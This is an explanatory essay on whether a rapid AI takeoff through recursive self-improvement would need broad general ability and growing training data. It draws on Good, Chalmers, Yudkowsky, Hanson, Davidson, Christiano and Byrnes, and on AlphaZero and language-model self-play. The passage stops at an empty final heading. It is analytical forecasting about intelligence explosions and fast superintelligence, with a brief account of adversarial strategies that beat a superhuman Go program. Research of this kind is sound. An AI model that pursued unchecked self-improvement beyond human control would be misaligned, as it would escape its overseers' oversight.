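# Whether rapid AI takeoff depends on broader general ability and more training data

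## What takeoff means and what it might depend on

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff would last between a few months and a few years. The usual reason for expecting one is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more. If that loop makes progress speed up, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses that term more strictly, only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It calls the milder case *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that speeds up even when nobody adds more human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs.

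People disagree about what such a loop would need. It might continue only if AI keeps improving across many fields and training on more data, or AI that is very good at AI research might be enough.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The case for an explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

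Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If each machine can design a better one, then machines keep getting better, but they need not improve at an increasing rate or ever get much better. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the missing assumption the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the thesis fails, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, halving each time. Every machine still designs a better successor, as Good said it could, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting level of intelligence.

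A different assumption about returns gives a very different result. Chalmers quotes an early example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process after a finite number of doublings, but the designers would still speed up substantially before then.

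A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes a case in between, in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Squaring a machine's intelligence then only doubles its rate of improvement, and growth over time is barely faster than linear.

Which of these is closest to the truth is an empirical question, and the old evidence is indirect. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites findings that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistor counts in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This is evidence against easy returns to hardware. The proportionality thesis, however, concerns the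 returns to intelligence in design, which could be better or worse. Chalmers finds the thesis fairly plausible. He argues that among humans, a relatively small difference in design capacity can separate someone who designs the computer from someone who designs nothing important. The comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about whether the pattern continues above the human range. Economists now model the problem with growth equations, whose results depend heavily on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

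### How developers make and improve a model

A current language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it in stages. In *pre-training*, they run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next fragment more accurately. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage.

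The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model practises on automatically scored tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Such a task is called a *reinforcement-learning environment*.

Developers usually put a deployed model inside software that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. This software is called the *scaffold*, or harness. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call a model an agent if it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not if someone calls it only once. An agent can edit its own scaffold while the underlying model's weights stay the same, so some self-improvement needs no new training.

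All of this takes computing power, or *compute*. Developers use *training compute* to produce a model, *experimental compute* for trial runs that show researchers which changes to the method help, and *inference compute* to run finished models, including those working on AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024, and the rest on experiments. Even a vast workforce of AI researchers would have to share the chips available for testing its ideas.

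*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 per year. This simple measure tracks only one modest level of performance, and methods that help a small model may help a large one by a different amount. AI researchers, human or artificial, can raise algorithmic efficiency without buying more chips, and improvements of this kind would drive a *software intelligence explosion*.

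### Ability, data and carry-over

Whether takeoff depends on broader ability and more data can be split into three questions. The first is whether the loop requires general ability or only research ability. The second is whether it requires more data, and if so, what kind. The third is whether all other abilities would follow if research ability took off.

Good defined his machine by its superiority in all intellectual activities, but his argument depends on only one of them, the design of machines. Chalmers generalized the point, arguing that an explosion needs a self-amplifying capacity, one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with that same capacity. Intelligence might be such a capacity, and so might programming ability. In the current debate the candidate is *research ability*, how well an AI does the work of improving AI. *General ability*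 is how well it does the wide range of other work that people do.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the narrow view in the 2024 *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*: "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." He pointed out that AI researchers at the leading companies work entirely on computers, so AI could speed up its own development without robots or laboratory biology. He also noted that some of the past decade's breakthroughs were simple, such as adding a normalisation step to the network or fixing a bug.

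But research might not be a narrow skill. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the last part of a researcher's job could be especially hard to automate, though he guesses that this would cause a delay of only a couple of years. Automating only part of the job limits the speedup. If AI did 70 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 30 per cent at their old pace, research would go a little over three times as fast, however good the AI became at its share.

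In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson expects companies to train AIs for research ability on AI research tasks, related subjects such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and general skills such as problem solving and staying coherent over a long project. On this view, an AI could run the loop while being useless at most jobs, but even this supposedly narrow route requires a broad set of skills beyond writing training code.

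Davidson divides data into quantity, quality and coverage, a breakdown he credits to Herbie Bradley. *Quantity* means more data of a kind developers already have, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding exercises of the same difficulty. *Quality* means better demonstrations of the same skills, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems. *Coverage* means data on knowledge and skills not yet represented. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them. More finished spreadsheets would add quantity without filling that gap.

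Training data can fall short in quantity or in coverage, and one shortage doesn't always mean the other. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue estimates that there are only about 300 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, of useful public human writing, which limits quantity. He also observes that where current systems perform poorly, the web nearly always has little material on the subject, or the relevant data is private, expensive or not digital. Another trillion tokens of ordinary web text would do little to fix these gaps in coverage.

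Davidson argues that a software intelligence explosion would not need a growing quantity of data. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. Data quality and coverage are more serious obstacles. Beyond the level of the best human experts, AI would have to create better training material than any that exists. And when it invented a new technique, its successors would not have a large body of human tutorials to learn it from. He expects both problems to slow the explosion but not to stop it from accelerating.

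There are two reasons for caution about this. First, Davidson thinks it quite plausible that a large fraction of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress came from better data, which would make past progress a less reliable guide to what algorithms alone can do. Second, his argument applies to a loop that is already running, and starting one may take a lot of new data. He accepts that data shortages might significantly delay when AI first matches human researchers, especially if skills learned through reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly to new tasks.

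The breadth of a takeoff may also depend on whether gains in AI research carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a *narrow acceleration*, in which AI gets better at improving algorithms ever faster while its effect on economic output does not accelerate. Their formal model treats research ability and general ability separately. In practice, they think the acceleration could extend to other work with answers that are easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. Such a takeoff would be very uneven but still significant.

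Chalmers saw the same possibility and a way around it. Growth in design ability would be enough if it brought the ability to build systems skilled at, say, medicine, even if it didn't bring medical skill itself. The current dispute over real-world data centers on whether the builders could do this without large amounts of data from real medical practice.

Setting carry-over aside, and counting only data that has to come from outside the loop, the possible answers are these:

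| | No growing supply of data needed | Growing supply of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Research ability is enough** | Davidson, at Forethought: better algorithms drive the loop, and AI produces much of its own training material | No clear champion, but the model of Cunningham and colleagues allows for it if a lack of data holds back research ability |
| **General ability needed** | Good, going by his definition of the machine | The economic loop in Cunningham and colleagues: useful AI raises income, which pays for more data and compute |

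Good fits the table only loosely, because he made no claim about training data in the modern sense and his argument would still hold under a narrower definition of the machine. The economic loop adds to the research loop, and a takeoff would depend on it only if the research loop were too weak to accelerate by itself. In that case, it would matter a great deal whether AI was good at work that customers pay for.

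### What would count as a stall

People who say that a takeoff would stall can mean different things, the most drastic being that progress stops. Some parts of AI development have hard limits. For example, if the low-level routines that run calculations on a chip already reach 50 per cent of their maximum efficiency, researchers can at most double that efficiency. For progress as a whole to stop, every important part would have to reach such a limit, or something outside the technology would have to intervene. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivational, in that people or the AI systems themselves might decline to build the next generation or might prevent others from building it.

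Less drastically, progress might speed up for a while and then fall back to about its earlier rate. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*, and think spurts are likely because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency roughly doubles. Further gains then depend on improving the other process, and if AI can't help with that, progress returns to the human pace.

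They use *fizzling out* for a loop in which the rate of growth falls as the technology improves, while outside inputs stay fixed. Real companies keep adding chips and staff, so a loop that fizzled out in this sense might look to outsiders like a return to ordinary progress.

The remaining kind of stall is a narrow acceleration, where AI research and a few similar fields speed up but most others do not. Someone who cares mainly about AI's effect on the economy might call this a stall, while someone watching only AI research would see a takeoff.

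Davidson argues that data problems would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping its acceleration, and he would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. Suppose successive steps in AI progress would have taken twelve months, then six, then three. If a data problem makes every step 50 per cent longer, they take eighteen months, nine, and four and a half, so progress still accelerates. The argument depends on the data problem lengthening each step by about the same proportion. If it left the first step unchanged, doubled the length of the second and quadrupled that of the third, each would take twelve months and progress would no longer accelerate.

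## AlphaZero and learning without human data

Board games provide the clearest case of an AI system improving very fast without human examples. In March 2016, AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained it to imitate the moves of human experts, then improved it through *self-play*, meaning games against itself. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from self-play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

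### How the program teaches itself

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess about what to play. The other is a numerical estimate of who will win. Both are useless at first because the network's weights start out random.

To choose a move, the program runs a *tree search*, which follows 1,600 possible lines of play from the current position. The search prioritises moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it has rarely tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the winner from there, and the program averages that estimate into the scores of the moves that led to it. Moves that keep scoring well get more visits, and each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability. These new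 probabilities are usually much better than the network's initial ones.

Training then pushes the network towards the results of the search. Suppose the network gives a move a 10 per cent chance, but after looking ahead the search spends 60 per cent of its visits on it. Training raises the 10 towards 60. It also moves the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. Both adjustments come from making one quantity smaller:

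$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's prediction of it. The search's move probabilities are **π** and the network's are **p**, and the middle term is smallest when the two match. The last term stops the weights, *θ*, from growing too large. The search then starts the next round of games from better guesses, so it finds better moves for the network to imitate.

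AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first training run, which lasted three days. After 36 hours it overtook the program that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

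### From Go to chess and shogi

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the first results in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and a fuller account in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). In chess and shogi, AlphaZero played against Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs that relied on human knowledge of the game and very fast search.

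| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games (2017 account) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time (2017 account) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time (2018 account) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Time to overtake an earlier champion program (2018) | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) |
| Final match (2018) | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo | Won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

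AlphaZero's training took more computation than the number of hours suggests. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised AI chips just to generate the games, so nine hours of chess training took about 45,000 chip-hours, or more than five years on one chip. Although AlphaZero needed no human data, it had to generate an enormous amount of its own.

### Why this worked for board games

The program needed only computing time to produce that data, because the exact rules of each game gave it a perfect simulator. It could work out what position would follow from any move, millions of times over, without waiting for anything in the outside world.

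AlphaGo Zero still needed the simulator after training. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games, its strongest version had a rating of 5,185. When Silver and colleagues turned off the search and had the network play its first guess, the rating fell to 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search. Much of the program's superhuman skill came from trying out moves in a perfect copy of the game before playing them.

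The rules also determined who had won. The usual human ways of scoring Go don't give a well-defined result if a game stops early, so the researchers used a stricter set of scoring rules for training, and every game then gave a correct training signal. The developers also used game results to check whether the program was improving. A new version of AlphaGo Zero took over the production of training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match against the current best version.

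Quick, clear feedback is much rarer in AI research than in the board games AlphaZero played. A program can quickly check whether a piece of code runs, but finding out whether a new training method helps a large model may require an expensive training run, and the answer may depend on which measure of ability the researchers choose.

### Where progress slowed

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. After the remaining 400,000 steps, it scored a little over 57 per cent in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, counting each draw as half a point, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. The comparison is rough because the programs had far more time per move in the match than in the tests during training, and because frequent draws compress the ratings. Progress slowed similarly in Go. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and took a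 day and a half to surpass the program that beat Lee Sedol, which was rated at 3,739 points. A second run with a network twice as deep lasted 40 days and finished about 1,450 points above that program.

This slowdown comes partly from the games. Nobody can improve on perfect play, and experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, so wins become scarce as players approach it. The method probably contributed too. People had fixed the size of the network, the amount of search and the training procedure. As the network gets better at predicting what the search will find, it learns less from each round. As AlphaZero played better, its training data improved, but its training method stayed the same, so this was not the loop Good had in mind, in which a machine designs its successor.

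Programs trained through self-play also had weaknesses that their high ratings hid. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that KataGo, a leading Go program that learned through self-play, loses to an unusual strategy built around a ring-shaped group of stones. One of the researchers learned to win this way without a computer's help. KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) described a new variant that still won 56 per cent of games against the updated program, even when KataGo searched very deeply. Self-play supplied almost unlimited training data, but the data didn't cover every kind of position, because a program that learns from its own games gets little practice in positions it never steers towards.

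### What carried over between games

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so the 44 million games of chess that AlphaZero played in training did not improve its Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

The learning algorithm, however, did carry over between games. Silver and colleagues used the same network design, search and settings for all three, apart from the amount of random exploration and the schedule for the size of training adjustments. AlphaGo Zero had taken advantage of the symmetry of Go's rules by making eight rotated and reflected copies of each position. AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero without using these copies.

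This difference bears on Chalmers's suggestion that an AI could build systems skilled at medicine without having that skill itself. Davidson uses the same distinction in discussing self-driving cars. But the three games are an easy test of whether a learning algorithm works on other tasks. All have two players, no hidden information and a clear result. People also still had to write each game's rules into the program and decide how to represent its board and moves.

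### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero revived an older debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff, and Hanson did not.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) understood Hanson to expect that progress would depend on a large stock of knowledge about each field and on specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero needed neither. It did without what people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result, with a simpler design than its predecessors. One laboratory built it, and Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. This happened without recursive self-improvement, which Yudkowsky had expected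 to make progress faster still.

He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play. But people studied the same closed system and took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He argued that anyone who still expected slow progress elsewhere would have to assume that the real world contains many vital facts that even a very fast thinker could not learn quickly.

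The experiments give some support to his emphasis on design. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same set of games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining two separate networks into one added about 600 more. DeepMind (2017) likewise attributed the program's strength and efficiency mostly to the new algorithm. However, the newer type of network came from image recognition research, so DeepMind also drew on work from the wider field.

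Hanson replied that the important question is how fast one system's abilities could grow compared with everyone else's, across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as a valuable addition to the many simple, general tools in computer science that already beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He expected more such tools, but saw no reason to think the next one would be the last one needed. In his experience, software solves most real problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and most of the work goes into the details. A program that does one thing well with one simple tool is therefore weak evidence about whether broad ability can be equally simple.

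Hanson's argument is stronger on breadth, because the case contains no evidence of a single system becoming good at many unrelated things. Yudkowsky's is stronger against the idea that the best performance must build on accumulated human knowledge. His comparison between centuries and three days is less convincing, because a person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly because each game took very little time or money, and it would lose much of that advantage in a field where each attempt is slow or expensive.

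AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records what might change Hanson's mind, including examples of single large innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. Later language models may be one such example. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post years later, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, standard design and a lot of computing power beat many specialised methods. These models had the breadth that AlphaGo Zero lacked, but they got it by training on a vast amount of human writing, the sort of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without.

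### Self-play for language models

Since 2025, researchers have tried to combine that breadth with self-play. Typically, one copy of a language model invents tasks and another tries to solve them, and both learn from the results. The difficulty is finding a substitute for the rules of Go.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trains a model on coding problems that the model writes itself. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer checks that the program runs safely and gives the same output every time. The model then practises predicting the output, working backwards from an output to an input, or writing a program that fits a set of examples. The computer checks each answer by running code, so no person has to mark it.

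R-Zero, another system from 2025, uses mathematical questions and has no such referee. It has the solver answer each question several times and trains on questions where 30 to 80 per cent of the answers agree, since these should be neither too easy nor too hard. But a badly posed question can also produce mixed answers. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge 200 questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth, and the proportion of invalid questions was even higher among those that passed the filter.

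To test whether bad questions were harming the solver, the researchers trained one model on the original questions and another on repaired versions. The two did about equally well early on, but the model trained on repaired questions finished with an average of 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the other. Bad questions therefore partly explain R-Zero's decline. A Go program doesn't have this problem, even when it plays badly, because the rules determine which moves are legal and who won.

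Other systems have levelled off without collapsing. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applied self-play to models that answer questions by searching for information. Both the smaller and the larger model peaked within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. *MM-Zero* (2026) is a counterexample, at least over the few rounds it covers. Its model practises on images that it generates by writing code. The model's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7 per cent to 54.1 per cent after three rounds, and the paper reports an average of 56.6 per cent after five, with no sign of a plateau.

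*J-Zero* (2026) tries to make up for the lack of fixed rules for checking answers by adding a judge alongside the model that sets the questions and the one that solves them. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, which has no definite answers. Unlike the rules of Go, a language model acting as judge can be wrong. In their survey of self-improvement research, Chen and colleagues found that systems with the most reliable checks, such as formal proof checkers, had the strongest results, and models that assessed themselves had the weakest.

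The "zero" in these names means only that nobody supplies further examples for the self-play stage. The language models have already been pre-trained on mostly human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random weights. The model in *MM-Zero* had also learned to follow instructions, and it scored 50.7 per cent before self-play. A gain of a few points from that start could come largely from making better use of what the model had already learned from people.

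These are mostly small models trained for a few rounds, so their plateaus are weak evidence about what a large company could achieve with far more computing power and better checks. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders can see only what the leading companies choose to publish about their work on self-improvement.

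## Human learning and the argument from evolution

AlphaZero learned without human examples, but only one board game at a time. People learn a far wider range of skills, and with much less data than a language model needs. The ability to learn a skill from little data is called *sample efficiency*. An AI as sample-efficient as a human might become good at most kinds of work without ever more training data. The human brain is the best evidence that such learning is possible, and its evolution may offer clues about how quickly intelligence can improve.

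### How much less data people need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over eighteen years of sixteen waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words, close to his figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which is correct for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the ratio is 50,000 for one trained on 10 trillion.

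The gap is also large for physical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that, even counting the previous sixteen years of moving around in the world as training, the teenager needs a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

Models still need more teaching and practice than people do after pre-training. An educated adult can learn a new programming language without many teachers, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write worked examples and marking guides to teach a model a new professional skill. In reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do it once or twice.

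### What the comparison leaves out

Patel estimates that counting sight and the other senses as well as words would bring a child's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which cuts the ratio to between tens and tens of thousands. He doubts that sensory data explains much, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. But a blind child can still hear, touch and move, so although no single sense is essential, a mind might still need some of them.

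The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain long before any child heard language. Some people consider this the human equivalent of pre-training. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the results. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes (at two bits for each of its three billion letters, it is closer to 750 megabytes), while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks it more likely that evolution found a good design for the learner, including what the brain should try to achieve as it learns, and that people acquire the knowledge itself during their lifetimes.

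But a short design can take a very large search to find. The 200 million tokens are the data needed to train one brain once the design exists, and don't include any of evolution's search for that design.

Even a small genome could hold some useful assumptions about the world. Researchers have brought reinforcement learning close to human sample efficiency on simple video games by building in assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. People lose much of their advantage in games where their usual assumptions don't help. This evidence is part of the debate over *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post that disputes whether people have a better learning algorithm. If the human advantage comes mostly from good starting assumptions, ordinary training might supply them to AI systems.

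In a narrow setting, better design has already closed the gap without such assumptions. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) described a program that reached superhuman scores on a set of Atari video games after about two hours of play on each, partly because it used larger networks.

Larger language models also learn more from each token, so size alone might seem to be a solution. Patel tests this with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their training runs in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

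$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term but leave the last one. When a developer balances size and data to make the best use of compute, the middle term is about 0.8 times as large as the last. Removing it lets the last term grow by a factor of about 1.8 with no increase in error. Since β is about 0.28, the model could then use eight to nine times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. That reduction is far too small to match human learning, and he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. But the formula describes only one family of networks learning from text, so we can't use it to work out how much data a different kind of learner would need.

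### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes an average of *k* others to split. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is even slightly above 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and activity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought that *k* for a self-improving AI would be well above 1, and he based this in large part on the evolution of the human brain.

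Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so the change from ape to human did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. Evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so if size were all that mattered, humans would probably have evolved from apes much faster. Yudkowsky infers that most of the difference lies in better algorithms.

He draws a second inference from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking had little value, evolution would have favored a smaller brain that used less energy, leaving more for the rest of the body. Brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

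Later improvements to the brain did not take much longer than earlier ones. By Yudkowsky's count, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. A mutation that improves an animal's reproductive success by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, and in a population of 500,000 this takes around 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits usually disappear. He argues that progress would have stopped if each improvement to the brain had brought far less benefit than the one before.

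Natural selection made the brain more intelligent, but that intelligence did not make selection more effective. An AI that redesigned itself would get better at redesign as it improved. If steady selection pressure produced steady gains in intelligence, the AI's growing skill at redesign should produce accelerating gains. Engineers can also plan several steps ahead, which evolution can't, so Yudkowsky expects them to find the same improvements with less effort.

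This is reasonable evidence against the idea that every small gain in intelligence needs vastly more hardware, but much weaker evidence for a particular value of *k*. Yudkowsky acknowledges that selection for intelligence probably became stronger as early humans competed more with their brains, so the pace of change may reflect this added pressure rather than easy improvements. Evolution also rewarded survival and reproduction, so a slightly cleverer ape may have had many more surviving children without being much better at solving problems, an advantage with no equivalent in AI research.

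### Hanson on accumulated knowledge

Robin Hanson replies that most human power lies in accumulated content and culture. People inherit tools, methods and facts that no one could have worked out alone, and a modern engineer's brain is much like that of a Stone Age hunter. On this view, the difference between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved greatly exaggerates the effect of a better brain.

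Yudkowsky develops a version of this objection in his paper, without attributing it to Hanson. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can talk to each other. Language let knowledge build up across generations, but a species can gain this ability only once. If gaining it produced most of the human advantage, further improvements in brain design might bring nothing comparable.

Yudkowsky answers that humans may be only slightly past the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and years of schooling, whereas an AI could copy a complete skill to a thousand other AIs. He finds it very hard to believe that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold. But he concedes that starting to share a little knowledge might have helped humans far more than going from there to perfect sharing would. He also concedes that records of past growth can't easily settle the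 matter.

Hanson's point also changes how to interpret the sample-efficiency comparison. A child's 200 million words contain the results of thousands of years of other people's trial and error. Students can learn algebra in a few months because other people have already invented it. The human case is therefore good evidence that a learner can absorb existing knowledge from little data, but humanity needed a great deal of experience to discover that knowledge. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could start with everything people have published, but it would then have to make its own discoveries, and in some fields it would have to wait for experiments.

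### Christiano on what evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questions a different part of the analogy in a passage of *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes. He points out that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes could make them much better at these things.

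Human abilities may have risen quickly because evolution began to favour them late, when easy improvements were still available. Similarly, if breeders selected dogs for speed for centuries and then started selecting for obedience, obedience might improve very quickly.

AI developers have wanted useful systems from the beginning, so they should find the easy improvements as they go. *Changing selection pressures argument*, an encyclopedia entry on Christiano's reasoning, therefore classifies it as an argument for continuous takeoff, without a sudden jump. Continuous progress can still be fast. In Christiano's version of a smooth takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

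His argument depends on developers not overlooking simple, powerful changes. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* treats this as the central issue because simple changes that made apes better at accumulating culture almost certainly existed. Companies have a strong incentive to adopt a change that immediately improves their models. They might miss one that requires a new kind of system, because early versions of that system could perform worse than the models they already sell.

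In another version of the analogy, evolution built a much faster learner, the human brain, and AI training will likewise produce an inner process that improves faster than training itself. Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. One important difference is that evolution could pass on almost nothing an animal learned during its life. Culture later let humans pass on an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost with each generation. AI developers already keep what a model learns, because it is in the weights, which they can copy at will.

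### Byrnes's brain-like route

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks developers have missed something. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new, brain-like kind of AI will replace language models and reach *superintelligence*, meaning it will figure things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. He expects this to happen suddenly and thinks a small group could do it.

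Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The instructions for building the brain fit in the genome. People with the same basic brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack, and that huge amounts of computing power and engineering work make up for its absence.

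Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which brings them quickly to the level of existing knowledge but gives them no clear way to go beyond it. Children don't depend on imitation this way. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created a new sign language together, which a language model trained without any grammatical text would not do. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which passed the human level without imitating anyone.

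He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could run an AI with human ability at human speed, and could train one from scratch with about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Once the new approach did anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, over at most about two years. As of 2025, he thought the approach was probably 5 to 25 years away.

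Such a takeoff would not need recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks that improving AI would be easy once people had the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort would be enough. Most other explanations of a rapid takeoff assume that improving AI is hard but that AIs will do the research themselves, with enormous and growing effort. In Byrnes's account, AIs doing research might shorten the last part of the process.

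Byrnes does not expect an AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at other things. He thinks its research skill would come from a general ability to work things out, which would also make it good at everything else. For example, it might know nothing about cryptocurrency, then spend a day reading and experimenting until it understood the subject better than any human expert. It would need access to information and some environment to learn in, but developers would not have to collect examples of each skill beforehand.

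### Objections to a sudden arrival

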